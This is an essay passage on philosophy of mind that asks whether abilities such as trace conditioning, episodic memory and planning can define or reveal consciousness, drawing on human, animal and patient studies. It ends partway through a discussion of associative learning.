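People who explain consciousness as a grasp of past and future are referring to some kind of "awareness of time", which can mean at least three things. A system *tracks* time if one of its states changes with elapsed time, as a kitchen timer's does. It *represents* time if it has states about the order of events or how long they took. A person *experiences* time when they hear a melody as one note following another.

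### Timers, diaries and rats

Tracking is easy to define without any mental word. A timer set to ten minutes starts with a stored value *s* of 600, which then changes every second without any new input:

new s = s − 1

The timer rings when *s* reaches 0. A burning candle also changes with elapsed time, so we may want to require that the system use its changing state to control something it does. A plant's internal clock still qualifies, because it controls when the leaves open.

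A diary program can represent one event as coming before another, which a timer doesn't do. Suppose the program stores a dentist's appointment at ten and a lunch at one. It can work out that the appointment is three hours before lunch and send the reminders in that order. It can also be wrong, if the dentist has moved the appointment. We can say that a state represents A as coming before B if the system uses that state to select actions that would succeed if A did come before B. This definition doesn't mention experience either. Acting today for tomorrow's needs also depends on representing time, but it requires more than that.

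Rats seem to represent short intervals. In *Temporal encoding in trace conditioning*, Cole, Barnet and Miller (1995) taught rats that a cue signalled something unpleasant, which came either immediately or five seconds later. The rats also learned that a second cue followed the first. Rats trained with the five-second gap responded less to the first cue than the other rats did, but more to the second. If the rats had stored only how strongly the events were linked, those with a weaker response to the first cue should have responded less to the second as well. Stored intervals would explain the result, because the second cue fell inside the gap, just before the unpleasant event was due. Cole and colleagues propose that even elementary associations include the timing of events, which leaves open whether rats feel time passing.

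### A succession of feelings

William James observed that a succession of feelings is not a feeling of succession. Suppose someone hears the notes C, D and E. If each experience contained only its own note, the person would have three experiences in order but would not hear a tune. The same is true of representation. A camera that overwrites each picture with the next represents every position of a moving ball but never its movement. A historian, by contrast, can think about the Normans before the Romans and still represent the Romans as earlier.

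People can represent a change without experiencing it as happening. They can see the second hand of a clock move, but they know that the hour hand has moved only because they remember where it was.

To explain this, James distinguished two meanings of "the present". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* explains, the strict present has no duration, so it cannot contain a movement or a melody. The present that people experience, which James called the specious present, lasts long enough to include a little change. Philosophers disagree about how experience includes this change. On one view, experiences are themselves spread out in time. On another, each experience is momentary but seems to include some of the recent past.

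The German philosopher Edmund Husserl developed the best-known account of how the past and future enter into present experience. When a listener hears the note D after C in a melody, they have an impression of D, a *retention* of C as just past, and a *protention*, or anticipation, of the next note. Retaining C differs from hearing it still sounding, which would make a chord with D, and from recalling it an hour later. Protention helps explain why a wrong note surprises a listener who hasn't deliberately predicted anything. *The protention-retention asymmetry in Husserl's conception of time consciousness* stresses that all three are parts of one act of perceiving, rather than separate acts of remembering, perceiving and expecting.

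A program can copy much of this structure. It might store the last two notes, each labelled with how long ago it sounded, register the present note and predict the next. By a functional definition, it would have retention and protention, but few people would conclude that it hears a tune. For Husserl, retention was a way of being *conscious* of a note that has just ended. If the definition includes the word "conscious", it excludes the program but becomes circular. The same difficulty affects other descriptions of experienced time, such as Endel Tulving's idea of being aware of oneself as having a past.

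### Clark and Squire's experiment

Even if no ability defines the experience of time, some temporal ability might show that a creature is conscious. The best-known candidate is a form of classical conditioning, in which a person or animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. For example, someone who repeatedly hears a tone and then feels a puff of air in the eye will start to blink at the tone. By itself, this kind of learning shows little about consciousness. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* cites evidence that even mammals' spinal cords can learn to link a cue with a shock. Researchers became interested in conditioning with a gap between the two stimuli.

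In *delay* conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the air puff arrives. In *trace* conditioning, the tone stops first, and the brain must keep some trace of it. *Sea Slugs, Subliminal Pictures, and Vegetative State Patients* (Bekinschtein, Peeters et al., 2011) gives typical timings. The delay version has an 850-millisecond tone, with the puff in its last 100 milliseconds. The trace version has a 250-millisecond tone, 500 milliseconds of silence and then the puff. The puff begins 750 milliseconds after the tone starts in both, so they differ only in whether the tone continues or gives way to silence before the puff.

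In 1998 the neuroscientists Robert Clark and Larry Squire compared the two procedures in healthy volunteers and in patients with amnesia. Participants heard two sounds, one of which predicted the puff, in six blocks of 20 trials. Their score was the percentage of trials with the predictive sound on which they blinked, minus the same percentage for the other sound. Afterwards, Clark and Squire assessed whether the volunteers had become aware of how the sounds and the puff were related.

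Clark reports small groups in *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems*: seven aware volunteers for each procedure, seven unaware volunteers for one procedure and three for the other, and four patients. Volunteers learned the delay version whether or not they could report the relation, but only those who could report it learned the trace version. The patients, who had amnesia from hippocampal damage, learned the delay version at a normal rate but failed to learn the trace version. Clark and Squire concluded that trace conditioning "requires the acquisition and retention of conscious knowledge".

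Their later experiments supported this. Volunteers doing a distracting task could still learn the delay version but not the trace version. In a study with only one sound and 20 people in each group, awareness scores correlated at 0.49 with trace learning and −0.13 with delay learning.

Another experiment used the gambler's fallacy. A puff followed the tone at random on half the trials. After several puffs in a row, volunteers expected no puff after the next tone, and after several tones alone, they expected one. Their blinks matched these expectations in the trace version but not in the delay version.

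However, "awareness" here means being able to report that one sound predicts the puff. The unaware volunteers were awake and presumably heard the sounds and felt the puffs, but they didn't know how the two were related. The study therefore connects learning across a gap with something like Block's access consciousness, but connecting such learning with experience requires a further argument.

### Disputes about the human results

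Other researchers have confirmed the trace result more often than the delay result. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) cites two replications of the finding that unaware people fail to learn across the gap. One of these, Knuttinen (2001), found that awareness also helped with delay conditioning. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* (Lovibond, Liu and colleagues, 2011) reports two experiments with Clark and Squire's procedure, in which only aware participants learned either the trace or the delay version. If that is right, awareness matters for this kind of learning with or without a gap.

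Measuring awareness is also difficult. People may work out the relation only when a questionnaire asks about it afterwards, but asking them during the experiment may make them notice it. Another problem is that people who know the puff is coming may blink on purpose. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* describes the role of these blinks as unsettled. If voluntary blinks account for much of the result, aware people may score higher only because they know when to blink.

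A more direct test of experience is to keep people from consciously perceiving the predictive stimulus. The psychologist Arne Öhman and colleagues did this by showing pictures so briefly, each followed by a masking image, that people couldn't report them. Masked pictures of snakes, spiders or angry faces still came to produce a skin response in anticipation of a shock.

Results for neutral stimuli are less clear. Bekinschtein and colleagues describe a study of masked words in which 4 of the 8 people who couldn't detect the words learned to anticipate a shock, compared with 2 of the 18 who could. When the researchers instead tested whether people could identify the words, 1 of the 10 who couldn't identify them learned to anticipate the shock, compared with 7 of the 12 who could. These groups are too small, and the results too inconsistent, to support either side.

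### How a simple device can bridge a gap

*Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* gives a reason a gap between two events might require consciousness. The brain can't have a ready-made circuit for every possible pair of events and interval between them, so it has to select the tone from everything else that happened and form a hypothesis about it.

But a device can bridge a gap without a hypothesis. Suppose a tone sets a stored value *e* to 1, and *e* falls by a fifth every 100 milliseconds after the tone stops. When a puff arrives 500 milliseconds later,

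e = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If each puff adds a tenth of *e* to the strength of a link between tone and blink, the strength reaches 1 after 31 pairings, and the device then starts blinking in response to the tone. Other sounds can leave traces too, but only those that regularly precede the puff will build strong links. To time the blink, the device could start a row of timers when the tone stops, and each puff could strengthen whichever timer had just run out. This shows that the task doesn't logically require consciousness, though the human brain may use conscious processes to do it.

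### Sea slugs and bees

Sea slugs can learn to link two events separated by a gap in time, using only a few neurons. Birch describes a study in which honeybees learned to expect sugar about five seconds after an odour. However, some of the odour may have lingered until the sugar arrived.

The bees may also have learned less than Clark and Squire's volunteers. Birch distinguishes *full* trace conditioning, in which the learner times its response to the interval, from *partial* trace conditioning, in which it only links the two events. The honeybees showed partial trace conditioning, while the human results concern the full kind. In another study, bumblebees received a second sugar reward 6, 12 or 36 seconds after a first. On average, they waited about a third of the interval before extending their tongues, and extended them more often as the reward came closer. This shows that bumblebees can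 learn intervals, but it isn't trace conditioning, because the first stimulus was food rather than a neutral stimulus.

According to *Fishnition*, a paper on cognition in fish, some researchers infer from such learning that honeybees and fruit flies are conscious. One can instead conclude that insects bridge the gap without consciousness, perhaps much as the device does. Bekinschtein and colleagues take this view of sea slugs and compare conditioning to wings, which evolved separately in insects, birds and bats. Animals that share an ability may have quite different mechanisms for it.

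In mice, flashing lights interfered with trace conditioning, which requires learning across a gap between stimuli, but not with delay conditioning. A distracting task has much the same effect in people. This similarity may mean that mice learn consciously, or only that trace conditioning uses attention in both species.

### Patients diagnosed as vegetative

In *Classical conditioning in the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, Bekinschtein, Shalóm and colleagues (2009) tested trace conditioning in patients with severe brain injuries. Of the 13 in a vegetative state, two learned to blink only at the predictive tone, and another four came to blink at both tones. Patients who learned tended to recover afterwards, while healthy people under the anaesthetic propofol did not learn.

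Bekinschtein and colleagues believe that the patients who learned were partly conscious but couldn't show it. This is plausible, since Scientific American's *Conditional Consciousness* put the share of incorrect vegetative diagnoses at about 40 per cent. Alternatively, these patients may have had enough working brain tissue to bridge the gap but not enough to be conscious. This would also explain why they tended to recover, since they would have had less damage to begin with. The results from anaesthetised volunteers don't settle the question, because propofol disrupts a lot of brain activity, any of which might be necessary for the learning.

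A later bedside test, reported in *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* (Sangare, Munoz-Musat and colleagues, 2024), gave a different result. The researchers touched a patient's finger, paused, and then pressed painfully on the nail. None of the 24 vegetative patients learned to pull away at the touch, but 17 of the 28 minimally conscious patients did. The test had only three trials, so it may have missed slower learners. Sangare and colleagues regard the response as a sign that certain networks in the cortex still work, and say it doesn't necessarily show consciousness.

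As with the command-following tests, a patient who fails may still be conscious. In data from more than 200 people, Bekinschtein and colleagues found that some could report the relation but never blinked in anticipation.

### Why the test cannot decide

For any bee or patient that learns across a gap, three claims can't all be true:

1. Only conscious beings can learn across a gap.
2. This one has learned across a gap.
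3. This one is not conscious.

The test supports the second claim, so someone who accepts the result must give up the first or the third. Repeating the test only makes the second claim more certain. The human studies support a version of the first claim for healthy adults, but the dispute is about whether it also holds for bees or for people with severe brain injuries.

Bekinschtein and colleagues give up the first claim for sea slugs and the third for patients. They can defend this by arguing that a patient's brain is human and so probably learns as other human brains do. But then their conclusion rests on this similarity as well as on the learning. An injured brain may also have lost its usual way of learning and rely on a simpler one.

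Birch suggests looking for a group of abilities that consciousness seems to help with in humans. In one experiment, people adapted quickly to a reversal in what an arrow predicted only if they saw the arrow consciously. If bees had several such abilities, and one kind of masking disabled all of them while leaving simpler learning intact, that would be better evidence of consciousness than any single test. It would still depend on Birch's assumption that conscious perception affects what an animal can do, and nobody has yet reported such a pattern in bees.

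## Memory: stored traces, recall of events and the feeling of reliving

Learning across a gap takes some kind of memory, but a bee that links an odour with sugar may not remember any particular flower. People who explain consciousness partly by the ability to remember last summer have something stronger in mind. "Memory" can mean at least three things:

- A *stored trace* is any lasting change that the past has caused in a system.
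- *Event recall* is representing a particular past event because one took it in at the time.
- *Reliving* is event recall that feels like going through the event again.

A dent in a car door is a stored trace of hitting a bollard, and the thermostat's bit is a stored trace of a cold spell, but only the thermostat uses its trace. Human skills also use stored traces, and they don't require recalling the events that left them. Someone who can ride a bicycle has kept the effects of many falls but may not recall any of them. Knowing a fact doesn't require recalling an event either, since most people who know that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela can't recall learning it.

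### Martin and Deutscher's conditions

The standard analysis of event recall comes from the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, who published "Remembering" in 1966. Their conditions, which Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote in full, amount to this:

1. The person now represents the past thing, within certain limits of accuracy.
2. The person observed the thing at the time or, if it was something private such as an itch, had it.
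3. The person's past experience of the thing helped to produce a lasting state, or a series of states, which helped to produce the present representation.

A person can represent something by describing, picturing or painting it. In Martin and Deutscher's best-known example, someone asks a painter for an imaginary scene. He paints a farmyard, down to the shape and colour of the house and the clothes people are wearing, and believes he is making it all up. His parents recognise a farm that he saw just once, as a child, and the details match too well for coincidence. Martin and Deutscher conclude that he is remembering the farm, although he doesn't think he is.

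If they are right, event recall requires neither a feeling of reliving nor the belief that the event happened. Some people would say instead that the painter's memory supplied the scene without his remembering it. The example can't settle this disagreement, which is about which common assumptions about remembering a case must meet to count as remembering, but it does show that the causal part of remembering can occur without the feeling.

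Martin and Deutscher worked mostly on the third condition. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory?*, explain why with the example of a man called Roger, who sees a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. He then starts making up stories about his life, and one happens to match the show exactly. He meets the first two conditions, but he isn't remembering, because the show played no part in producing his story.

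Suppose Roger had told his friend Lane about the show before the accident, and Lane tells him about it afterwards. The show helped cause what Roger now says, but only through Lane, so Roger has relearned the story. To exclude such cases, Martin and Deutscher require that a state the show left in Roger himself be active when Lane prompts him. They allow prompting if this condition is met. If Lane's story brings back the colour of the magician's gloves, which Lane never mentioned, Roger has begun to remember.

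In another case, a hypnotist at the show leaves Roger so suggestible that he later accepts whatever Lane says about the show. This time the show did leave an active state in Roger, but the state only makes him believe Lane. Martin and Deutscher therefore require the state to be a "structural analogue" of the event, somewhat as the groove of a gramophone record is of the music. According to Sutton and Windhorst, this means only that the trace has at least as many features as the number of details the person can give.

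A memory trace can be outside the body. Martin and Deutscher imagine creatures who each receive a metal box at birth and can remember only while connected to it. The creatures don't consult their boxes but simply remember, as people do, so Martin and Deutscher count this as real remembering. They also imagine a student who burns chemical formulae into his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch during an examination. He doesn't remember what the book said, even though the whole causal chain stays within his body.

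The analysis mentions "experience", but it isn't circular. For anything public, one can replace "experience" with "taking in through the senses", and none of the three conditions requires recall to feel like anything. Someone who recalls an itch must have felt one, but need not feel it again while recalling it.

The limits of accuracy cause more trouble. In an example from Sutton and Windhorst, someone sees a car crash in poor light and later recalls one of the cars as blue. A friend correctly says it was green, and the witness comes to recall it as green. Because that detail comes from the friend, the witness doesn't remember it by the third condition, even though the new recollection is more accurate. Sutton and Windhorst find this odd. It seems acceptable if we apply the conditions to one detail at a time, since the witness remembers the crash and learned the colour from the friend. But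 they argue that recall routinely mixes details from several sources, and if so, people remember less of what they recall than they think.

### Tulving's change of definition

The psychologist Endel Tulving also began with a definition that left out how recall feels. In 1972 he introduced the term "episodic memory" to contrast with "semantic memory", then a recent name for the memory of facts, concepts and word meanings. He wrote that episodic memory receives and stores information about "temporally dated episodes or events" and how they are related in time and space. In *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard gives the example of someone who learns over coffee in Caracas that the city is the capital of Venezuela. The memory of the café is episodic, and the memory of the fact is semantic.

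*Perspectives on Episodic-Like and Episodic Memory* (Pause, Zlomuzica and colleagues, 2013) points out that researchers can test this first definition by behaviour alone. Tulving kept to the same approach in his 1983 book, which listed 28 differences between the two kinds of memory, only one of which was how recall feels.

In 1985 Tulving made autonoetic, or "self-knowing", consciousness a requirement for episodic memory. This kind of consciousness makes people aware that a remembered event is part of their own past. He paired semantic memory with "noetic" consciousness and skills with "anoetic" consciousness. He supported this with the case of a patient he called N.N., later known as K.C., who had suffered severe brain damage in an accident. K.C. had kept much of his general knowledge but could not recall events from his own life. Tulving concluded that he had lost autonoetic consciousness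 and kept the other two kinds.

But K.C. had lost both the recall of events and the feeling of reliving them. We would expect this if Tulving's requirement were correct, but also if the feeling were merely a usual effect of recalling an event. De Brigard adds that K.C.'s injuries were widespread. They affected his sense of smell, his motivation and part of his field of vision, so they can't show that one part of the brain is dedicated to autonoetic consciousness.

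The definition then became circular. Episodic memory requires autonoetic consciousness, which Tulving said gives the remembering of past events its special "flavor". He explains this flavour only by saying that it distinguishes remembering from perceiving, imagining or dreaming. Someone who has never remembered an event in this way couldn't use either term to understand the other.

Sant'Anna, Michaelian and Andonovski, in *Autonoesis and episodicity*, describe autonoesis more informatively as the feature by which a memory is experienced as coming from a past event or experience. They mean this only to identify what the word refers to, and it still contains "experienced". The philosophers Jérôme Dokic and Jordi Fernández do without that word, saying that an episodic memory represents *itself* as caused by the person's past experience. This isn't circular if we again read "experience" as taking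 something in, but a program could then easily meet this description by adding "my camera recorded this" to every entry it stores.

Sant'Anna and colleagues also distinguish what makes a memory episodic from how people can tell that it is. Martin and Deutscher's painter illustrates the difference, since on their analysis he recalls a particular event but can't tell that he does. Even if most people recognise their memories by autonoetic consciousness, it doesn't follow that a memory must have it to be episodic.

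### De Brigard's case against the requirement

De Brigard argues that "autonoetic consciousness" isn't a valid scientific concept and that episodic memory wouldn't require it even if it were. He begins with Tulving's definitions, which are inconsistent. In 1985 Tulving said autonoetic consciousness distinguishes remembering from imagining, but a few lines later he said people also need it to imagine their own future. In 1997 he and two colleagues defined it as awareness of one's existence across time, without mentioning memory. By 2002 he was describing it as awareness of the time in which past events happened.

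One could reconcile these definitions by treating remembering and imagining the future as two forms of "mental time travel". De Brigard objects that people also imagine how past events might have gone differently, and that this feels much the same although such events belong neither to the past nor to the future. He also cites a 2007 study by Demis Hassabis and colleagues of five patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. The patients gave very sparse descriptions of imagined new experiences, whether these were set in the future, in the present or at no particular time. De Brigard infers that the common element in remembering and imagining is the mental construction of a scene that unfolds in space and time. This counts against the idea that autonoetic consciousness is essentially about one's personal past and future, but it doesn't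 show that anyone recalls events without such consciousness.

For that, De Brigard needs actual cases. He assumes Tulving didn't mean that episodic memory without the feeling is inconceivable, only that human minds or brains don't allow it, so one clear exception would be enough. Three patients seem to provide exceptions:

- J.V., aged 50, lost his memory of his own past. After treatment he could report past events again, but without the usual sense of intimacy.
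- M.L., aged 36, had a brain injury that disconnected the prefrontal cortex from the medial temporal cortex on the right side. He reported a feeling of "subjective distance" from his memories of events since his recovery.
- R.B., aged 43, was cycling when a car hit him. He could apparently recall particular incidents from his life, but they didn't feel as though they had happened to him.

None of the three cases is decisive. It is unclear whether J.V. had recovered his memories or relearned what had happened, and on Martin and Deutscher's analysis relearning isn't remembering. M.L. is a better case, because he had lived through the events he recalled, but recall that feels distant may still have some of the feeling that Tulving meant. R.B.'s description fits best, but De Brigard warns that it first appeared in a philosophy article and that he knows of no published clinical assessment.

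People without visual imagery provide more evidence. M.X., aged 56, suddenly lost the ability to picture things. He did as well as other people on a delayed test of visual memory, but rated his memories as much less vivid. Larger studies compared people who have ordinary imagery with people who have aphantasia, meaning little or no visual imagery. According to De Brigard, the people with aphantasia gave low ratings for the vividness, emotion and coherence of their memories, but showed little or no impairment in accuracy or recognition. One of the studies he cites, however, asked people to draw from memory and found that those without imagery did worse on objects, but not on their locations.

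This shows that accurate recall doesn't need vivid mental images. But autonoetic consciousness was supposed to be awareness of an event as part of one's own past, which someone could have without any image. A person who remembers an argument at breakfast may have no image of the kitchen and still feel strongly that they were there.

Infants also pose a problem for Tulving's rule of thumb that children under four don't yet have an episodic memory system. De Brigard cites research in which nine-month-olds remembered a demonstrated sequence of actions for up to a month, and 20-month-olds for up to a year. In another study, 18-month-olds looked towards the part of a screen where a mean-looking character had appeared the day before. These children clearly kept information from particular occasions. It is not known whether they also relived those occasions, but De Brigard finds it hard to believe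 that his own children didn't.

### The remember/know test

Tulving thought that autonoetic consciousness could be measured by asking people whether they "remember" something or just "know" it. In his 1985 experiments, people studied a list of pairs such as "musical instrument" and "violin". They then tried to recall the second words three times: without help, with the category as a cue, and with the category and the word's first letter. For each word they recalled, they said whether they remembered its occurrence in the list or just knew it had been there. "Remember" answers were more common without help than with the most help.

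The psychologist John Wixted showed that memory strength alone explains such results better than two kinds of memory do. People may say "remember" when a memory is strong and "know" when it is weak. If so, their answers may measure only how strong a memory is, not a separate kind of consciousness.

The test also depends on people using the words as Tulving did, reserving "remember" for reliving events and "know" for facts and concepts. Sharda Umanath and Jennifer Coane reported in 2020 that neither ordinary speakers nor psychologists outside memory research used the words this way. Only memory researchers came close, presumably because they knew Tulving's work.

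In 2024 Zaman and colleagues compared the test with other questionnaires about how memories feel. People recalled events from their own lives in one experiment and events from a video in the other. The researchers used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers vary together. If "remember" measures autonoetic consciousness, it should group with questions about re-experiencing the event or travelling back in time, but it didn't for either recent or remote events from people's lives. Instead, "remember" grouped with "know". De Brigard counts that against the test too, but opposite answers to one question could easily end up in the same group, so the failure to group with re-experiencing is the more serious problem.

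De Brigard accepts that most people vividly relive many events from their lives, and a bad test doesn't show that people never do. But a bad test complicates his other argument, because if researchers can't validly measure autonoetic consciousness, low ratings from people with aphantasia don't establish that they lack it. His case that Tulving's requirement lacks support is therefore more convincing than his case that it is false.

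### Whether recall without reliving is episodic

A defender of Tulving can reply that these patients and infants have only semantic memory, even of their own past. De Brigard answers that Tulving introduced episodic memory to explain how people recall a single occurrence, such as the appearance of the word "pillow" in a list, as opposed to knowing what a pillow is. These patients and infants do recall single occurrences. De Brigard concludes that either they do so with semantic memory, which removes the original reason for the distinction, or episodic memory sometimes lacks the feeling of reliving.

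The first option seems less damaging than he suggests, since semantic memory already covers single events. Many people know that a battle took place near Hastings in 1066. They know what happened, where and when, but nobody thinks they remember it. The psychologist Stanley Klein made a similar point about what, where and when. But the feeling of reliving isn't needed to distinguish knowing about the battle from remembering one's own breakfast. Martin and Deutscher's second condition already distinguishes them, because the person was present only at the breakfast. M.L. was also present at the events he recalled after his recovery, so if traces of them produced his recall, it was event recall whatever it felt like.

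Another defence is that there are two kinds of episodic memory, one with autonoetic consciousness and one without. De Brigard replies that the feeling then can't show whether a memory is episodic or semantic, as Tulving wanted it to. That is right, but the feeling can still distinguish reliving from other kinds of event recall. The remaining dispute is largely about whether "episodic memory" should name the broader kind or the narrower one. Tulving's 1972 definition supports the broader use and has the advantage that researchers can apply it without first finding out what someone feels.

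De Brigard also suggests why some recall feels like reliving. He thinks each memory has components of varying strength, and that only those above a threshold reach awareness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the spatial component of a memory has a strength of 0.9, the conceptual 0.8, the visual 0.5 and the emotional 0.4. A person with a threshold of 0.7 would be aware of where the event happened and what it was, while someone with a threshold of 0.3 would also be aware of how it looked and felt. Both might describe it in the same words. The model is a proposal to test, but it treats reliving as something to explain instead of as part of the definition of memory. De Brigard leaves it to theories of consciousness to explain what it is for a component to reach awareness.

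### What scrub jays remember

If episodic memory doesn't require reliving, animals may have it, but researchers have to rule out simpler kinds of learning. According to *Episodic memory in animals?*, a rat can learn to press the left lever for water and the right one for food. It then has information about what is where, but ordinary association explains this without any memory of a particular event, so the important question is whether an animal also remembers *when* something happened.

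Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, tested scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it. The jays prefer wax worms (moth larvae) to peanuts, but the worms rot. In each trial, a jay hid one food in one side of a sand-filled tray and, 120 hours later, hid the other food in the other side. Four hours after that, the jay could search both sides, so the worms had been there for either 4 or 124 hours. In the tests, the researchers removed all the food and replaced the sand before the jays searched, so there was no food to see or smell.

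One group of jays had learned in earlier trials that worms rot when left for 124 hours. A second group had always found fresh worms, because the researchers secretly replaced the old ones. A third group had found that worms left for 124 hours were missing, as if another bird had stolen them. The analysis includes the 17 of 23 jays that hid both foods in the tests. The table shows which side of the tray they searched first.

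| What the jays had learned | Worms hidden 4 hours ago | Worms hidden 124 hours ago |
|---|---|---|
| Old worms rot | 80 per cent searched the worm side | All searched the peanut side |
| Worms stay fresh | All searched the worm side | All searched the worm side |
| Old worms disappear | All searched the worm side | 29 per cent searched the peanut side |

The jays that had always found fresh worms still went to the worm side after 124 hours. The jays in the first group therefore can't have switched to peanuts simply because they forgot where the worms were. Clayton and Dickinson concluded that the jays remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

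Later experiments support this. *Why might animals remember?*, a review of episodic memory in animals, reports that jays change their search if they find that worms have rotted at an unexpected rate. It also reports that jays can learn to look for worms after a long interval but not a short one, which wouldn't happen if their memory of the worms just faded.

A more recent attempt to repeat the original finding gave less clear results. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, gave each bird four trays, two of which it had never been able to use. If jays only avoid old worms, they should search the other three trays equally, but if they remember the nuts, they should favour the nut tray. Only 4 of 11 birds completed both tests. All four went to the worm tray first after 4 hours, but only one went to the nut tray first after 76 hours, as expected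 by chance. Over the whole test, the birds searched the nut tray most after the longer delay, but with so few birds this could easily be due to chance.

A jay could produce even the original result without thinking back to the moment when it hid a worm. Its memory of each hiding place could include a value that falls with time, like the trace *e* in the conditioning example, and the jay could skip any worm whose value was too low. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Episodic Memory in Animals*, describe computer models meant to explain the jays' behaviour in this way, by combining associative learning with a mechanism for tracking the age of a memory. Whether that counts as remembering *when* depends on how strict the definition is.

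### The dispute over "episodic-like"

Clayton and Dickinson called the jays' memory "episodic-like" because an animal that can't talk shows no obvious behavioural sign of autonoetic consciousness. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, defend the term. They use it mainly to describe how researchers assess a memory, by behaviour instead of verbal report, and leave open whether the animal relives anything. They also think the underlying memory systems may differ. Bird brains are organised differently from mammal brains, and cuttlefish, which pass some of the same tests, have no hippocampus.

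De Brigard thinks the term is unnecessary. If having episodic memory depends only on what a system does with information, a jay either has it or doesn't, and whether the jay feels anything is a separate question. Madan, in *A Definition Stuck in the Past* (2026), similarly proposes defining episodic memory by testable representations of what happened, where and when, and treating the conscious experience of recollection as a separate component. People's reports of reliving would still count as supporting evidence in humans, but claims about other species wouldn't depend on them.

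Boyle and Brown set out the argument that this proposal is meant to avoid. According to this argument, having episodic memory requires the feeling of re-experiencing, and nobody can demonstrate that feeling in an animal, so nobody can demonstrate episodic memory in one either. They question both premises. Tulving described the feeling in conflicting ways and gave little evidence that episodic memory requires it. On the second premise, Boyle has argued that the feeling has several parts, such as representing how an event was laid out in space and time, and that researchers can look for each.

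They mention another reply, which accepts that episodic memory requires the feeling of reliving and then treats any sign of episodic memory as a sign of that feeling. This reply needs further support, because otherwise every record of what, where and when would count as a sign that something relives the past. Similarities between brains could provide it. When a chickadee hides food, each hiding event produces its own pattern of activity in the hippocampus. The pattern returns shortly before the bird retrieves that food, but not when it merely visits the place. This is good evidence that the bird stores something about the particular event, but not yet that it relives the event.

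Other sceptics say that animals have a different kind of memory. Some of them think human episodic memory has to be arranged as a narrative or include a feeling of remembering. Boyle and Brown compare such differences in memory with those between hearts, which have two chambers in fish, three in amphibians and four in mammals and birds, but are all hearts. It is hard to know whether a difference makes an animal's memory a variant of episodic memory or a different kind of memory. Neither passing nor failing a test settles this. Chimpanzees failed one what-where-when task, in which they relied on an association with location, but Davies and Clayton note that people sometimes fail such tasks too.

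### A log with time stamps

Madan's definition is meant for animals, but its three elements also fit a simple machine. Suppose a home security program writes a line in a file whenever a sensor responds, such as "front door opened, hall, 4 March, 14:03". The line records what happened, where and when, and the program can use it to tell the owner that someone came in before the window broke. If such a representation is all that episodic memory requires, the program has episodic memory. The program also fits Tulving's 1972 definition.

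The stricter tests for animal memory don't exclude the log. Davies and Clayton list three criteria: the content must include what, where and when, these must form a single representation, and the animal must be able to use it flexibly. The log keeps all three in one line, and the owner can search it for purposes nobody had in mind when the program wrote it. Researchers also test whether animals can answer an unexpected question about a detail that didn't matter at the time. A security camera that stores every picture can meet this test too, because its recordings will show details such as the colour of the postman's bag.

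Martin and Deutscher's conditions exclude some logs. A file that is never read doesn't produce a present representation, and a robot that looks up a file written by another robot didn't observe the event. But a robot seems to meet all three conditions if records from its own camera directly guide what it does. It is more like the creatures with the metal boxes than the student with the marked palm, because it doesn't have to read its records as a person reads a diary.

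A definition could require recall to rebuild the past from fragments, as human recall does, instead of copying it. That would exclude an exact log, but it would also disqualify recall for being accurate. Someone who recalled every detail of a dinner correctly would remember it better than other people do. A program can also meet the requirement, by rebuilding a scene from fragments and getting some of it wrong.

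A condition about biological function would work better. *How do we know if animals remember?* proposes that an animal has episodic memory if its memory system has the same basic functions as episodic memory, where a function is an effect for which evolution selected the system. A security log has no such function, because people designed it. But Davidson's swamp duplicate, a copy of a person formed by chance, would have no evolved functions either. On its second day it could describe its first in detail, and it would be strange to deny that it remembered anything.

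Requiring recall to feel like reliving excludes the log if the log feels nothing. It also excludes the painter and makes the definition depend on experience again. A weaker requirement is that the original event was experienced, whatever the recall is like. The painter would qualify, because he presumably saw the farm consciously as a child. This definition wouldn't be circular, because it would explain remembering partly by experience but not experience by remembering. But researchers couldn't use memory to test whether a scrub jay is conscious, because they would first have to know whether it experienced hiding the worm.

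## Planning: from learned habit to imagined future

A scrub jay that hides a worm is also providing for a later meal. Whether it *plans* that meal depends on how much planning requires. Roughly from weakest to strongest, "planning" can mean:

- *Behaviour that pays off later.* The system does something now that brings a benefit later.
- *Choice by cached value.* It picks the action with the highest stored estimate of how good that action has been.
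- *Model-based planning.* It works out from a stored model of the world what each action would lead to, and picks the one with the best result.
- *Acting for an absent need.* It plans in this way for a need that it will have later but doesn't have now.
- *Imagining oneself in the future.* A person has some experience of what a future situation would be like for them.

Only the last of these mentions experience.

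If every behaviour with a later benefit counted as planning, the term would be too broad to be useful. Nicola Clayton, the psychologist who had tested the scrub jays' memory, said in a 2007 news report by Milius that geese don't necessarily plan when they fly south, because they may only be responding to cues. Such responses can be inherited. Some German blackcaps migrate south-west for the winter and others west to Britain. When researchers bred them in captivity, the young birds headed in the same direction as their parents, wherever they had grown up.

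### Learning to value a tool

Choice by cached value can look much more deliberate. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, describes an animal that stores two kinds of value. One is the value *v* of doing a certain thing in a certain situation, and the other is the learned worth *w* of the situation itself. Some situations, such as having food, also have an inborn worth *u*. When the animal is in situation S, does B and ends up in situation S′, both stored values change:

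change in v(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

change in w(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The learning rate α determines how far each value moves towards the worth of what came next. The second equation lets worth spread backwards from food to whatever comes before it. In Lind's example, a rabbit often hears a click just before getting food. The click becomes rewarding in itself, so the rabbit will learn to do things that produce only a click.

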